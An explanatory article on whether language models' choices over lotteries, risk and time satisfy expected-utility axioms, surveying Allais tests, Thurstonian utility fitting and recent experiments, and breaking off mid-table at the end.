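# Do language models choose like expected-utility maximizers? Experiments on lotteries, risk and time

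## Expected utility and how it is tested on a language model

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a consistent agent chooses between options with uncertain results. According to the theory, the agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, and values an option at the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose this way. They offer a model gambles, urns with unknown contents, or payments at different dates, and check whether the pattern of its answers is one the theory permits.

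Expected-utility theory is less restrictive than newcomers tend to expect. An agent can consistently turn down a bet that pays more on average and still follow the theory. Experimenters also differ in what they mean when they call a model "rational."

### Lotteries and their averages

A lottery, also called a gamble or prospect, is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to one. A coin flip for $100 is a lottery with a 0.5 probability of $100 and a 0.5 probability of $0. A sure $40 is also a lottery, with a single outcome at probability 1. When the outcomes are sums of money, the lottery's expected value is their probability-weighted average, which for the coin flip is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50.

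Expected utility has the same form, with utilities in place of dollars. If a lottery L yields the outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and u(x) is the utility of outcome x, then

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example in which three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and utilities 10, 5 and 0, so the expected utility is 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5. The outcomes can be holidays or states of the world as well as sums of money.

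The prizes of a lottery can themselves be lotteries. Suppose a weighted coin yields lottery P with probability 0.6 and lottery Q with probability 0.4. If P has a 0.7 chance of a car and Q has a 0.2 chance of the same car, this mixture of P and Q has a 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 chance of the car. Two of the four axioms below concern such mixtures.

### The four axioms and what follows from them

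Nobody can observe a utility directly. An observer can at best find out how an agent ranks its options. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a set of conditions on such rankings, and showed that an agent who meets them behaves as if it had utilities and averaged them. In the usual modern form there are four:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent ranks one above the other or is exactly indifferent. Someone who simply cannot compare a week in Rome with a coin flip for a week in Paris violates it.
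- Transitivity: someone who ranks a car at least as high as a boat, and the boat at least as high as a bicycle, ranks the car at least as high as the bicycle.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would not risk death for $10 at any probability, however small, violates it.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

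Each of these is open to dispute. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. Suppose an agent ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, but strictly prefers A to C. If it starts with A, it will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A, so it ends up with A again and one dollar less.

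Many people who doubt the continuity axiom when the bad outcome is death will still cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a very small chance of being killed. Independence is the most criticized axiom because many people violate it without feeling foolish, most famously in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

An agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. This result is the von Neumann-Morgenstern representation theorem. Li has written the proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every inference, and the proof's central construction is simple enough to follow by hand.

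The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff best. We assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. We then offer a lottery between the two and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the agent finds the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. If it is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. With more destinations, the same procedure gives each one a utility.

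Any lottery over these holidays then reduces to a single number. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing each prize in the lottery with the Cardiff-or-Amsterdam gamble it finds equally good. This leaves one gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The chance of Cardiff in that gamble is the sum of each prize's probability times its utility, which is the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a higher chance of Cardiff, the best prize, so ranking lotteries by expected utility reproduces the agent's own ranking.

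The values 0 and 1 for the two ends were arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have been 4, and the agent would have made the same choices. The agent's ranking therefore determines its utilities except for the zero point and the unit, much as one temperature has different readings in Celsius and Fahrenheit. For the same reason, it makes no sense to ask whether $100 has more utility for one model than for another.

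The theorem also does not specify how an agent arrives at its choices. An agent can satisfy the axioms without ever calculating an expected utility. Even if a model writes out a calculation for each question, its choices across questions can still violate the axioms.

### Consistent rankings, expected utility and expected money

An agent can rank sure outcomes consistently and still have no consistent attitude to risk. Completeness and transitivity are enough to assign numbers to a finite set of outcomes so that better ones get higher numbers, but any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, so their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two coin flips, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in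 the same order but gives the second coin flip the higher average, 5.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) define coherent preferences as complete and transitive. They had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, which is good evidence of transitivity but not evidence about lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues treat the expected utility property as a separate hypothesis and test separately whether the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its outcomes.

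An agent can maximize expected utility without maximizing expected money. Suppose an agent whose utility for money is u(x) = √x is offered a choice between $40 for sure and a 50% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of $50, so an agent that maximizes expected money would take it. For the square-root agent, the sure $40 has a utility of √40 ≈ 6.32, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. It therefore maximizes expected utility by taking the $40.

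The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that an agent finds as good as the lottery. Here it is $25, because √25 = 5. This agent would take $26 over the lottery but would turn down $24. An agent is risk-averse if its certainty equivalent is below the lottery's expected value, risk-neutral if the two are equal, and risk-seeking if the certainty equivalent is higher. Under expected utility theory, the shape of u determines which of these an agent is. The square-root function flattens as it rises: the first $25 adds 5 units of utility, and it takes another $75 to add 5 more. An agent with such a function accepts a lower average payoff in exchange for safety. A function that steepens as it rises makes an agent risk-seeking.

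| Utility function | Utility of a sure $40 | Expected utility of a half chance of $100 | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √x (risk-averse) | 6.32 | 5 | $25 | the $40 |
| x (risk-neutral) | 40 | 50 | $50 | the gamble |
| x² (risk-seeking) | 1,600 | 5,000 | about $70.71 | the gamble |

All three agents satisfy all four axioms, but only the one in the middle row maximizes expected money. Researchers often compare models with that agent. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 language models with a risk-neutral maximizer of expected payoff that they call *economicus*, and they describe models as more rational the closer they come to it. Their questions are based on three pairs of lotteries, one of which offers a choice between an 80% chance of $5,000 and a sure $3,500. *Economicus* gambles because the expected value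 is $4,000. The square-root agent takes the sure money because its certainty equivalent for the gamble is only $3,200.

In another pair, a 33% chance of $100 against a 34% chance of $96, *economicus* prefers the first option because its expected value is 36 cents higher, while the square-root agent narrowly prefers the second. So the square-root agent, which maximizes expected utility perfectly, disagrees with *economicus* on two of the three pairs when the amounts are gains. The comparison with *economicus* is a fair measure of how close a model comes to maximizing expected money, but a bad score doesn't show that the model's preferences are inconsistent.

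A single choice can almost never show that an agent violates expected utility, because some utility function will fit it. A test needs two or more choices that the axioms link. Suppose an agent chooses a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100. Mixing each option half and half with getting nothing produces a 50% chance of $40 and a 25% chance of $100. The independence axiom requires the agent to choose the 50% chance of $40. If it switches to the other option, no utility function fits both choices, whatever its attitude to risk.

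### Putting the question to a model

Most of the experiments use a forced choice, a prompt that requires the model to name one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues present two states of the world as options A and B, ask which the model would prefer, and end by telling it to answer only "A" or "B". Ge and colleagues use a similar prompt for gambles. It first announces two options with different payoffs and uncertainties, then tells the model to answer with a letter (some versions also ask for a sentence of explanation or a little mathematics), and finally describes the two lotteries.

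The experimenter then sends the same prompt many times. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so identical prompts can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer, and at 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged. Both teams generally used a temperature of 1 and ten repetitions per prompt.

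Ten repetitions is a small sample. A model that picks the gamble 70% of the time in the long run will pick it five times or fewer in about 15% of batches of ten. Ge and colleagues tried 50 repetitions and found that their overall results changed little. That is reassuring about averages over many questions, but less so about any single question.

Next, the experimenter swaps the options. Many models tend to choose one letter regardless of which lottery it labels, so each lottery has to appear as A in half the prompts and as B in the other half. Ge and colleagues also use gain and loss versions of each pair, the three styles of explanation, and further versions that show a record of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. Together with the swap, these variations produce 324 questions per model from only three pairs of lotteries, so the underlying gambles vary little.

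Payoffs in experiments on language models are nearly always hypothetical. Economists who study people often pay out one of the chosen gambles in real money, so that a careless answer can cost the subject money. A language model cannot keep or spend money, and its output sometimes includes this point.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, print the reasoning that the model Qwen-3-8B wrote when asked to choose between $20 and $30, with "Indifferent" as a permitted answer. The reasoning alternates between the larger sum and the point that an AI cannot receive money, includes guesses about what the user might be testing, and ends on "Indifferent", but the model then answered B, the $30. That choice is sensible, but it is hard to tell whether it expresses something like a preference of the model or the model's best guess at the answer that a question of this form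 calls for.

That trace exists because Qwen-3-8B can run as a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A conversational model is tuned for dialogue and answers without those steps. When the prompt asks for a one-letter reply, a reasoning model can still work out both expected values first, but a conversational model has no room to write down a multiplication. The same prompt may therefore measure a quick inclination in one model and the result of a calculation in another. Ge and colleagues found that swapping the order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models' answers but barely changed those of the reasoning models.

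### From answers to preferences

All of this yields frequencies, for instance that a model took the gamble in 30% of trials. The theory is about preferences, and something has to connect the two. The common device is a choice rule, according to which the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage in utility. Tak and colleagues use the logistic form

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τ·ΔU + b)),

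where ΔU is the utility of the gamble minus that of the sure sum, τ sets how sharply choices respond to the difference, and b is a general lean for or against gambling regardless of the amounts.

Under this rule, very different agents can gamble equally often. Suppose a model gambles in 30% of trials in the earlier choice between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100. An agent with square-root utility, τ = 0.64 and no lean would gamble at that rate, and so would an agent whose utility equals the dollar amount, with τ = 0.1 and a lean of −1.85 against gambling. The first agent is risk-averse because of its utilities, while the second has risk-neutral utilities and a habit of choosing the safe option.

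To distinguish a curved utility function from a fixed tendency to pick one option, the experimenter has to vary the amounts. The experimenter holds the gamble constant and raises the sure sum from a few dollars. The sum at which the model picks each option half the time is an estimate of its certainty equivalent. How that estimate changes as the prizes grow helps to separate the two explanations.

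A choice frequency of exactly one half is the most ambiguous result. A model that always answers "A" takes the gamble every time it is listed first and never when it is listed second, so its pooled count looks the same as that of a model split evenly between the two options. Ge and colleagues use two measures that detect this. Decisiveness is the average share of the more frequent answer across prompts, which is one for this model. Order consistency is one minus the average gap between the choice rates in the two orders, which is zero.

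Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model answers "A" whichever option is listed first, it is often indifferent between the two. When they offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000, so its answers depended on the options. Across many models, treating "always A" as an even split also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fitting.

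The evidence from Mazeika and colleagues rules out the crudest explanation, but it does not quite establish indifference. An agent that is indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,001 to the car. But they varied the sum by thousands of dollars, so GPT-4o may have had no settled ranking over a wide range of amounts. That would violate completeness, but a forced choice is badly suited to detecting the violation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if we equate preference with choice, completeness follows automatically as long as the agent has to choose something. A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" forces the model to choose.

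## Comparing the utility of a lottery with the utilities of its outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's utilities for sure outcomes carry over to gambles by comparing its estimated utility for a lottery with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The two are always equal in the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction, because it derives utilities from choices between lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues instead estimated utilities from how often a model picks one option over another, so the two could differ. They found that the two are closer in more capable models.

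### From choice rates to utilities

The raw data are forced choices, with the answers averaged over both orders of the options. Mazeika and colleagues turn the resulting rates into utilities by fitting a Thurstonian model. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed this model in the 1920s for comparisons such as which of two crimes is more serious.

In a Thurstonian model, an option has no fixed utility. Each time the option comes up, its utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the agent picks the option with the higher draw. The probability of picking x over y is then

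P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If both options have variance 1 and their means are 1.6 apart, the agent picks the better one about 87% of the time. If the means are only 0.3 apart, it does so about 58% of the time. The fitting program looks for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed rates, and the fitted mean serves as the option's utility.

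Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so the procedure starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often. It then repeatedly adds pairs of outcomes that have similar fitted means and have each appeared in few comparisons, and refits the utilities. The fitted utilities predict held-out choices better in larger models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same link between capability and coherence when models choose among real-world tasks, though it cites work by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence.

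### The test itself

The experimenters present each lottery as a text option, such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". The model chooses between the lottery and other options, and the fit gives the lottery its own utility, U(L). The experimenters then average the fitted utilities of the lottery's outcomes, weighted by the stated probabilities. The gap for that lottery is the absolute difference between this average and U(L), and a model's score is the mean gap over all lotteries.

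Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fit gives $0 a utility of −1 and $100 a utility of 0.6. A 50/50 lottery between them should have a utility of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.2. If its fitted utility is −0.5, the gap is 0.3. The actual utilities in the paper run from roughly −3 to 3, so a gap of 0.3 would be about 5% of the range.

Suppose also that a sure $20 has a utility of −0.5 and a sure $35 a utility of −0.2. The model then treats the gamble as worth $20, while its utilities for sure sums imply a value of $35. Both figures are below the gamble's expected value of $50, so the model is risk-averse on either one. The gap therefore measures how badly the utilities of sure sums predict the model's attitude to the gamble, rather than how risk-averse the model is.

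Mazeika and colleagues also used implicit lotteries, which are uncertain events without stated probabilities, so the model has to supply the probabilities itself. One example is "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", whose outcomes are wins by individual candidates.

For both kinds of lottery, the mean gap falls as the model's score on MMLU rises. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, which the researchers use to measure capability. For implicit lotteries the correlation is −67.6%, so a linear fit to MMLU scores explains about 46% of the variation between models. Many of the models belong to a few families, such as Qwen and Llama, whose members share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. The most capable models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

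Mazeika and colleagues take the result for implicit lotteries as a sign that models do more than "plug-and-chug" with the probabilities in the prompt. I put less weight on the election example because the probabilities hardly matter if the candidates have similar utilities. If three candidates have utilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% give an expected utility of 0.53, and reversing the probabilities gives 0.47. A model that gave "a Democrat wins" the utility of a typical Democratic candidate would come close to either figure.

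Another experiment in the same paper has a control that the election example lacks. It uses 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that differ in how likely they are to lead to each of two end states. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states come closer to the probability-weighted averages of the end states' utilities. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, for example by making hard work lower the chance of a promotion, the fit became much worse, so the utilities of the starting states in these scenarios depend on which end state is likely to follow.

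### Two sources for a utility scale

Averaging the utilities of outcomes requires knowing how far apart those utilities are, which a ranking alone does not show. In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that anyone could learn these distances from people's choices, according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the distances between utilities from preferences over lotteries. A Thurstonian model instead infers them from noise in the agent's choices, placing two options far apart if the agent rarely picks the worse one. For example, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reuses the method with σ fixed at 1 for every item, so the unit of utility is the standard deviation of the noise. If an agent's choices had no noise, it would always pick the better option, and the fit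 could recover its ranking but not the distances.

The lottery test thus assumes that the scale derived from noise is also the scale that governs risk, which expected utility theory does not guarantee. For example, a perfect expected-utility maximizer might have utility 0 for $0 and 1 for $100 on the scale derived from lotteries, so that the even gamble has utility 0.5. This agent might also make more mistakes when choosing between poor options than between good ones, picking the gamble over $0 in 64% of trials and $100 over the gamble in 78%. With all variances at 1, these rates put the gamble 0.5 above $0 and 1.1 below $100, the same distances as in the example above. The agent therefore shows a gap of 0.3 even though it violates no axiom.

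With only this one gamble, any fitted utility between −1 and 0.6 is compatible with expected utility. If the noise scale differs from the lottery scale in more than its zero point and unit, it is the wrong scale for averaging, but the fault is in the measurement rather than the agent.

A large gap could have several causes, but a very small gap over a wide variety of lotteries would be good evidence for expected utility. If U ranks lotteries as the model does, and U(L) equals the average utility of L's outcomes for every lottery L, then the model ranks lotteries as an expected-utility maximizer would, wherever the numbers came from.

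Some evidence suggests that the fitted distances correspond to something inside the models. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a network's internal activations, to predict each outcome's Thurstonian mean and variance. In larger models, the probes accounted for the choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. This makes it more plausible that a single internal quantity underlies both kinds of choice. But a probe trained on Thurstonian utilities learns to reproduce whatever spacing they have, so it can't be used to check whether the spacing is right for gambles.

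The researchers also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stay stable when the language, punctuation, wording or option labels change, and when long software-engineering logs precede the question. The correlations were high throughout, but a correlation can be high even when the spacing between utilities changes considerably. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, x and x² have a correlation of about 0.97, yet an agent with utility x is risk-neutral and an agent with utility x² is risk-seeking.

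Larger changes of context also seem to matter. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment setting shifts its ranking of countries. Readers of *Utility Engineering* objected that the paper's "exchange rates" between lives in different countries shrink when the prompt spells out who dies under each option. Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities need not be the same. Mazeika also agreed that a model has no single utility function, and said that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. This reply about the exchange rates seems reasonable to me, but it makes the distances between utilities harder to treat as a fixed property of the model.

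### Position bias and noisy estimates

The scale also depends on counting "always A" answers as indifference. If they come from a position bias instead, averaging over both orders brings the fitted utilities closer together.

If the model from the example, with choice rates of 87%, 64% and 78%, answered "A" in half of all prompts regardless of content, the averaged rates would be about 69%, 57% and 64%. With the variances still at 1, the fitted distance between $0 and $100 would fall from 1.6 to about 0.7, and the gap would fall from 0.3 to about 0.13. The model would be no closer to expected utility, because the gap would still be about 19% of the distance. A fit that held the overall spread of the utilities constant would undo this uniform shrinkage, so gaps are easier to compare when researchers divide them by the spread.

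Position bias of this kind can't explain why the gap falls with capability. Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer in larger models, so the squeezing should be worst in small models, yet small models have the larger gaps.

A bias that appears only when one of the options is a lottery would be more misleading. If a model handles lotteries poorly and answers "A" whenever it sees one, averaging over the two orders makes the lottery look tied with every other option, and its fitted utility ends up near the middle of the scale. The predicted utility of a lottery that mixes good and bad outcomes also tends to be near the middle. In the example, with the middle at 0 and the prediction at −0.2, the gap between this model's fitted and predicted utilities is 0.2, a better result than the 0.3 of a model that did weigh the gamble. To detect this, the experimenter has to look at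 each order separately. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does this by reading the probabilities of the two labels directly. Within a single prompt, a model that is indifferent and has no bias towards the first option should give each label a probability of one half.

I think the most plausible rival explanation of the trend is measurement error. Because the utilities are estimates, the mean absolute gap can't reach zero even for a model that obeys expected utility exactly. If the fitted utilities of the gamble and its two outcomes each have an independent standard error of 0.2, the average gap for such a model will be about 0.2. Larger models answer more consistently, which should make the estimates more precise, so the gap would fall even if larger models treated lotteries the same way as smaller ones.

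Readers who reran the code found such errors, with some fits placing $600,000 above $800,000. Mazeika replied that swaps between neighbouring amounts are to be expected with noisy data, and that the dollar amounts often come out in the right order when the experimenters ask about every pair. The team had asked about roughly 2n·log(n) pairs for n outcomes, which is about 6,200 pairs for 500 outcomes if the logarithm is natural. Asking about only some of the pairs is sensible for estimating a ranking. For the lottery test, it would help to know how large a gap the same procedure finds for a simulated agent that obeys expected-utility theory.

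### The gap that a violation would produce

Knowing the gap for agents that violate the theory would help just as much. The table uses the invented utilities from above, −1 for $0 and 0.6 for $100, and assumes the fit has no error. Expected utility predicts −0.2 for a 50% chance of $100 and 0.44 for a 90% chance.

| How the agent treats the lottery | Gap at a 50% chance | Gap at a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
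| Averages utilities correctly | 0 | 0 |
| Treats 50% as 42% and 90% as 71% | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Ignores the probabilities and averages the two prizes equally | 0 | 0.64 |
| Looks only at the worse prize | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| Answers by position whenever it sees a lottery | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The distortion in the second row systematically violates expected utility and is about as large as psychologists have estimated for people. At even odds, though, its gap is 0.13, smaller than the 0.2 that a perfectly consistent agent could show through estimation error alone. The agent in the third row ignores the probabilities completely, which a gamble at even odds can't reveal. A falling average gap is therefore good evidence that models are moving away from crude habits such as looking only at the worse prize, but weak evidence that they have stopped distorting probabilities.

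Taking the absolute value also hides the direction of the error. A model that undervalues every lottery by 0.2 gets the same score as one that overvalues or undervalues each lottery by 0.2 at random, though only the first has a consistent attitude that its utilities don't predict. Reporting the signed gap separately for each probability would distinguish the two. Experimenters can also avoid the utility scale by using linked pairs of choices that test an axiom directly.

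### Utilities as incentives

Even if the utilities are accurate, they might influence only answers to questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some readers objected that no painting was at risk and that the question was just another way of asking for a preference. Mazeika answered that what a language model says is effectively what it does.

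Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more demanding test, in which the outcome was supposed to depend on the quality of the model's work. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over four groups of outcomes: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The models' preferences were very coherent by the usual standard, since the utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and the worst of the 28 fits reached 0.889.

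The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. In each prompt, the model was told about a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. For each comparison, the model wrote two texts, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

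The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for that text. Larger differences in utility did not produce one either, and neither did letting the models reason first, which Zhou and Ackerman tried on the essays.

The judges could detect better work. When the researchers added an exhortation about the importance of the competition, the text won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. When they told a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled", its text won 61.2% of the time. Offering a harmful outcome as the prize lowered the win rate to 40.5% against a competition with no stated prize, so at least some prizes do affect the models' writing.

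The models were capable of better texts than they wrote for prizes from the top of their rankings. The exhortation improved on another prompt, but texts written for these prizes won only 48.6% of direct comparisons with that prompt. So the models did not behave like an expected-utility maximizer whose effort doesn't lower its utility. Such a maximizer would write its best text for any prize it values at all, and a better prize couldn't improve on that.

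Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. I think this is right for the behaviour they measured, which was only the quality of writing. They left out the most advanced models because of cost. They offered the models no gambles, so their result doesn't show that the models violate expected utility. They cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

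## Tests of the axioms and the Allais problem

The Allais problem, which tests independence, is the best-known pair of choices for testing an axiom directly. The version below has payoffs that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in 1979.

### Why the usual answers fit no utility function

Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and also between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. In the first choice, 80% took the sure $3,000. In the second, where both probabilities were a quarter as large, 65% took the chance of $4,000. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them must have switched from the smaller prize to the larger one.

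Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, set out why no utility function fits that switch. Let $0 have utility 0, which the theory allows because the zero point is arbitrary. Someone who takes the sure $3,000 must have

u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000).

Someone who then takes the 20% chance of $4,000 must have

0.2·u(4,000) > 0.25·u(3,000).

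Multiplying both sides of the second line by four gives 0.8·u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first line. Risk aversion does not remove the contradiction. An agent with utility √x prefers the sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, because √3,000 ≈ 54.8 and 0.8 × √4,000 ≈ 50.6, but it also prefers a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000, by 13.7 to 12.6.

The switch violates independence because the lotteries with smaller probabilities are the original lotteries mixed with a chance of getting nothing. Suppose a game ends with nothing 75% of the time and otherwise offers the original choice. Planning to take the $3,000 then gives a 25% chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of $4,000.

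Economists call this switch the common-ratio effect. Another version of the problem shows the common-consequence effect. Both options include a 66% chance of receiving an amount z. Option A adds a 33% chance of $2,500, and option B adds a 34% chance of $2,400. Since z contributes equally to both expected utilities, it should not affect the choice. Yet 83% of people chose A when z was $0, and only 18% did when z was $2,400, which makes B a sure $2,400.

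One explanation for the switch is regret. Someone who turns down a sure $3,000 and wins nothing knows they would otherwise have had the money, whereas someone who loses the 20% gamble would probably have won nothing with the other option either. Koch and colleagues let the utility of an outcome depend on what the rejected option would have paid, and show that preferences over these richer outcomes satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and still produce the Allais pattern. The switch is therefore inconsistent only if money is all that matters about an outcome. This defence is less natural for a language model that answers a hypothetical question and never finds out what either option paid.

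Random errors are a more serious complication for tests on models. According to *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the common-ratio effect, but the usual test is biased against expected utility when choices are noisy. Under the logistic choice rule from earlier, cutting both probabilities to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so the agent makes more mistakes. An expected-utility maximizer that gambles in 20% of trials on the original pair will gamble in about 41% on the scaled-down pair. It will show the Allais pattern in about 33% of trials and the reverse pattern in only 12%.

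However, noise of this kind cannot make a single agent choose its less preferred option more than half the time. Random error is therefore a poor explanation if a model usually takes the sure sum in the first Allais problem and the riskier gamble in the second, over many repetitions and with the options in both orders.

The violation can also be small. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) considers the Allais choices predicted by cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people distort probabilities. Changing the mixture probabilities by 0.02 is enough to make those choices consistent with independence. A pass-or-fail score would not distinguish a violation this small from ignoring the probabilities altogether.

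### Questions for each axiom

Tak and colleagues wrote questions to test all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and gave them to small open models, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

To test completeness, Tak and colleagues ask each question twice with the options swapped, for example $100 today against $105 tomorrow. A model fails if it labels the options incomparable or if its answer depends on their order. Mazeika and colleagues would count a model that answers "A" both times as indifferent, but Tak and colleagues count it as violating completeness. Their stricter reading is fairer here, because an indifferent model could have answered that it was indifferent.

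In the transitivity test, the model compares three options two at a time. In one example, the options are telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death. The score is the share of triples without a cycle, and poor models can score well. A model that picked "A" or "B" at random would avoid a cycle in three-quarters of triples. A model that always answered "A" would also pass on the example in the order Tak and colleagues print it, ranking the lie first, silence second and the truth last.

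The continuity test offers a choice between $20 for sure and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. The experimenters raise p from 0% to 100% in steps of five points and expect the model to switch once from the sure sum to the lottery. A model that switches back and forth rightly loses marks, since a higher p only improves the lottery. But an agent that refused every lottery with any chance of the $10 would also switch just once, at 100%, so it would get a perfect score even though it violates continuity.

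To test independence, Tak and colleagues compare a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after they mix both lotteries with a third. Their printed example offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is at least as good whatever happens, so the choice only requires comparing $30 with $20. People who violate independence in the Allais problem would get this right, because it involves no trade-off between a larger prize and a better chance.

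In the sample prompts for continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues also tell the model to maximize its monetary gain, because they need to know which lottery it prefers before they can build the mixtures. These questions therefore test whether a model can apply a given goal consistently, rather than whether it has consistent preferences of its own.

Models with thinking enabled complied with the axioms more often than models without it. Tak and colleagues conclude that non-thinking models "often fail to satisfy even basic rationality requirements" and that using them in economic settings is therefore ungrounded. They use reasoning models for their main analyses of risk, ambiguity and delayed payments. Steering models towards emotions such as fear or anger reduced compliance modestly, and stronger steering reduced it further.

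Failures on Tak and colleagues' questions are more informative than passes. They always took the model's most likely answer, so random sampling can't explain a failure. The questions are also easy, so a non-thinking model that contradicts itself on them has a real problem. But a reasoning model's high score doesn't show how it would choose when the larger prize is less likely and the prompt sets no goal.

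### Reading preferences from token probabilities

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster are much more positive about models that answer without thinking. They asked 12 such models to choose from pairs of investment portfolios, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter.

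For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster calculated exact choice probabilities from the logits, the internal scores that determine how likely each token, or piece of text, is to come next. The difference between the logits of "A" and "B" determines the odds between the two answers, so they needed only one run of the model instead of repeated samples. For most of the closed models, they estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. They also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove the effect of position, except in the reflexivity test, which measures that effect.

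| Condition | What a perfect score of 1 requires | Range over the 12 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | All probability falls on the letters offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
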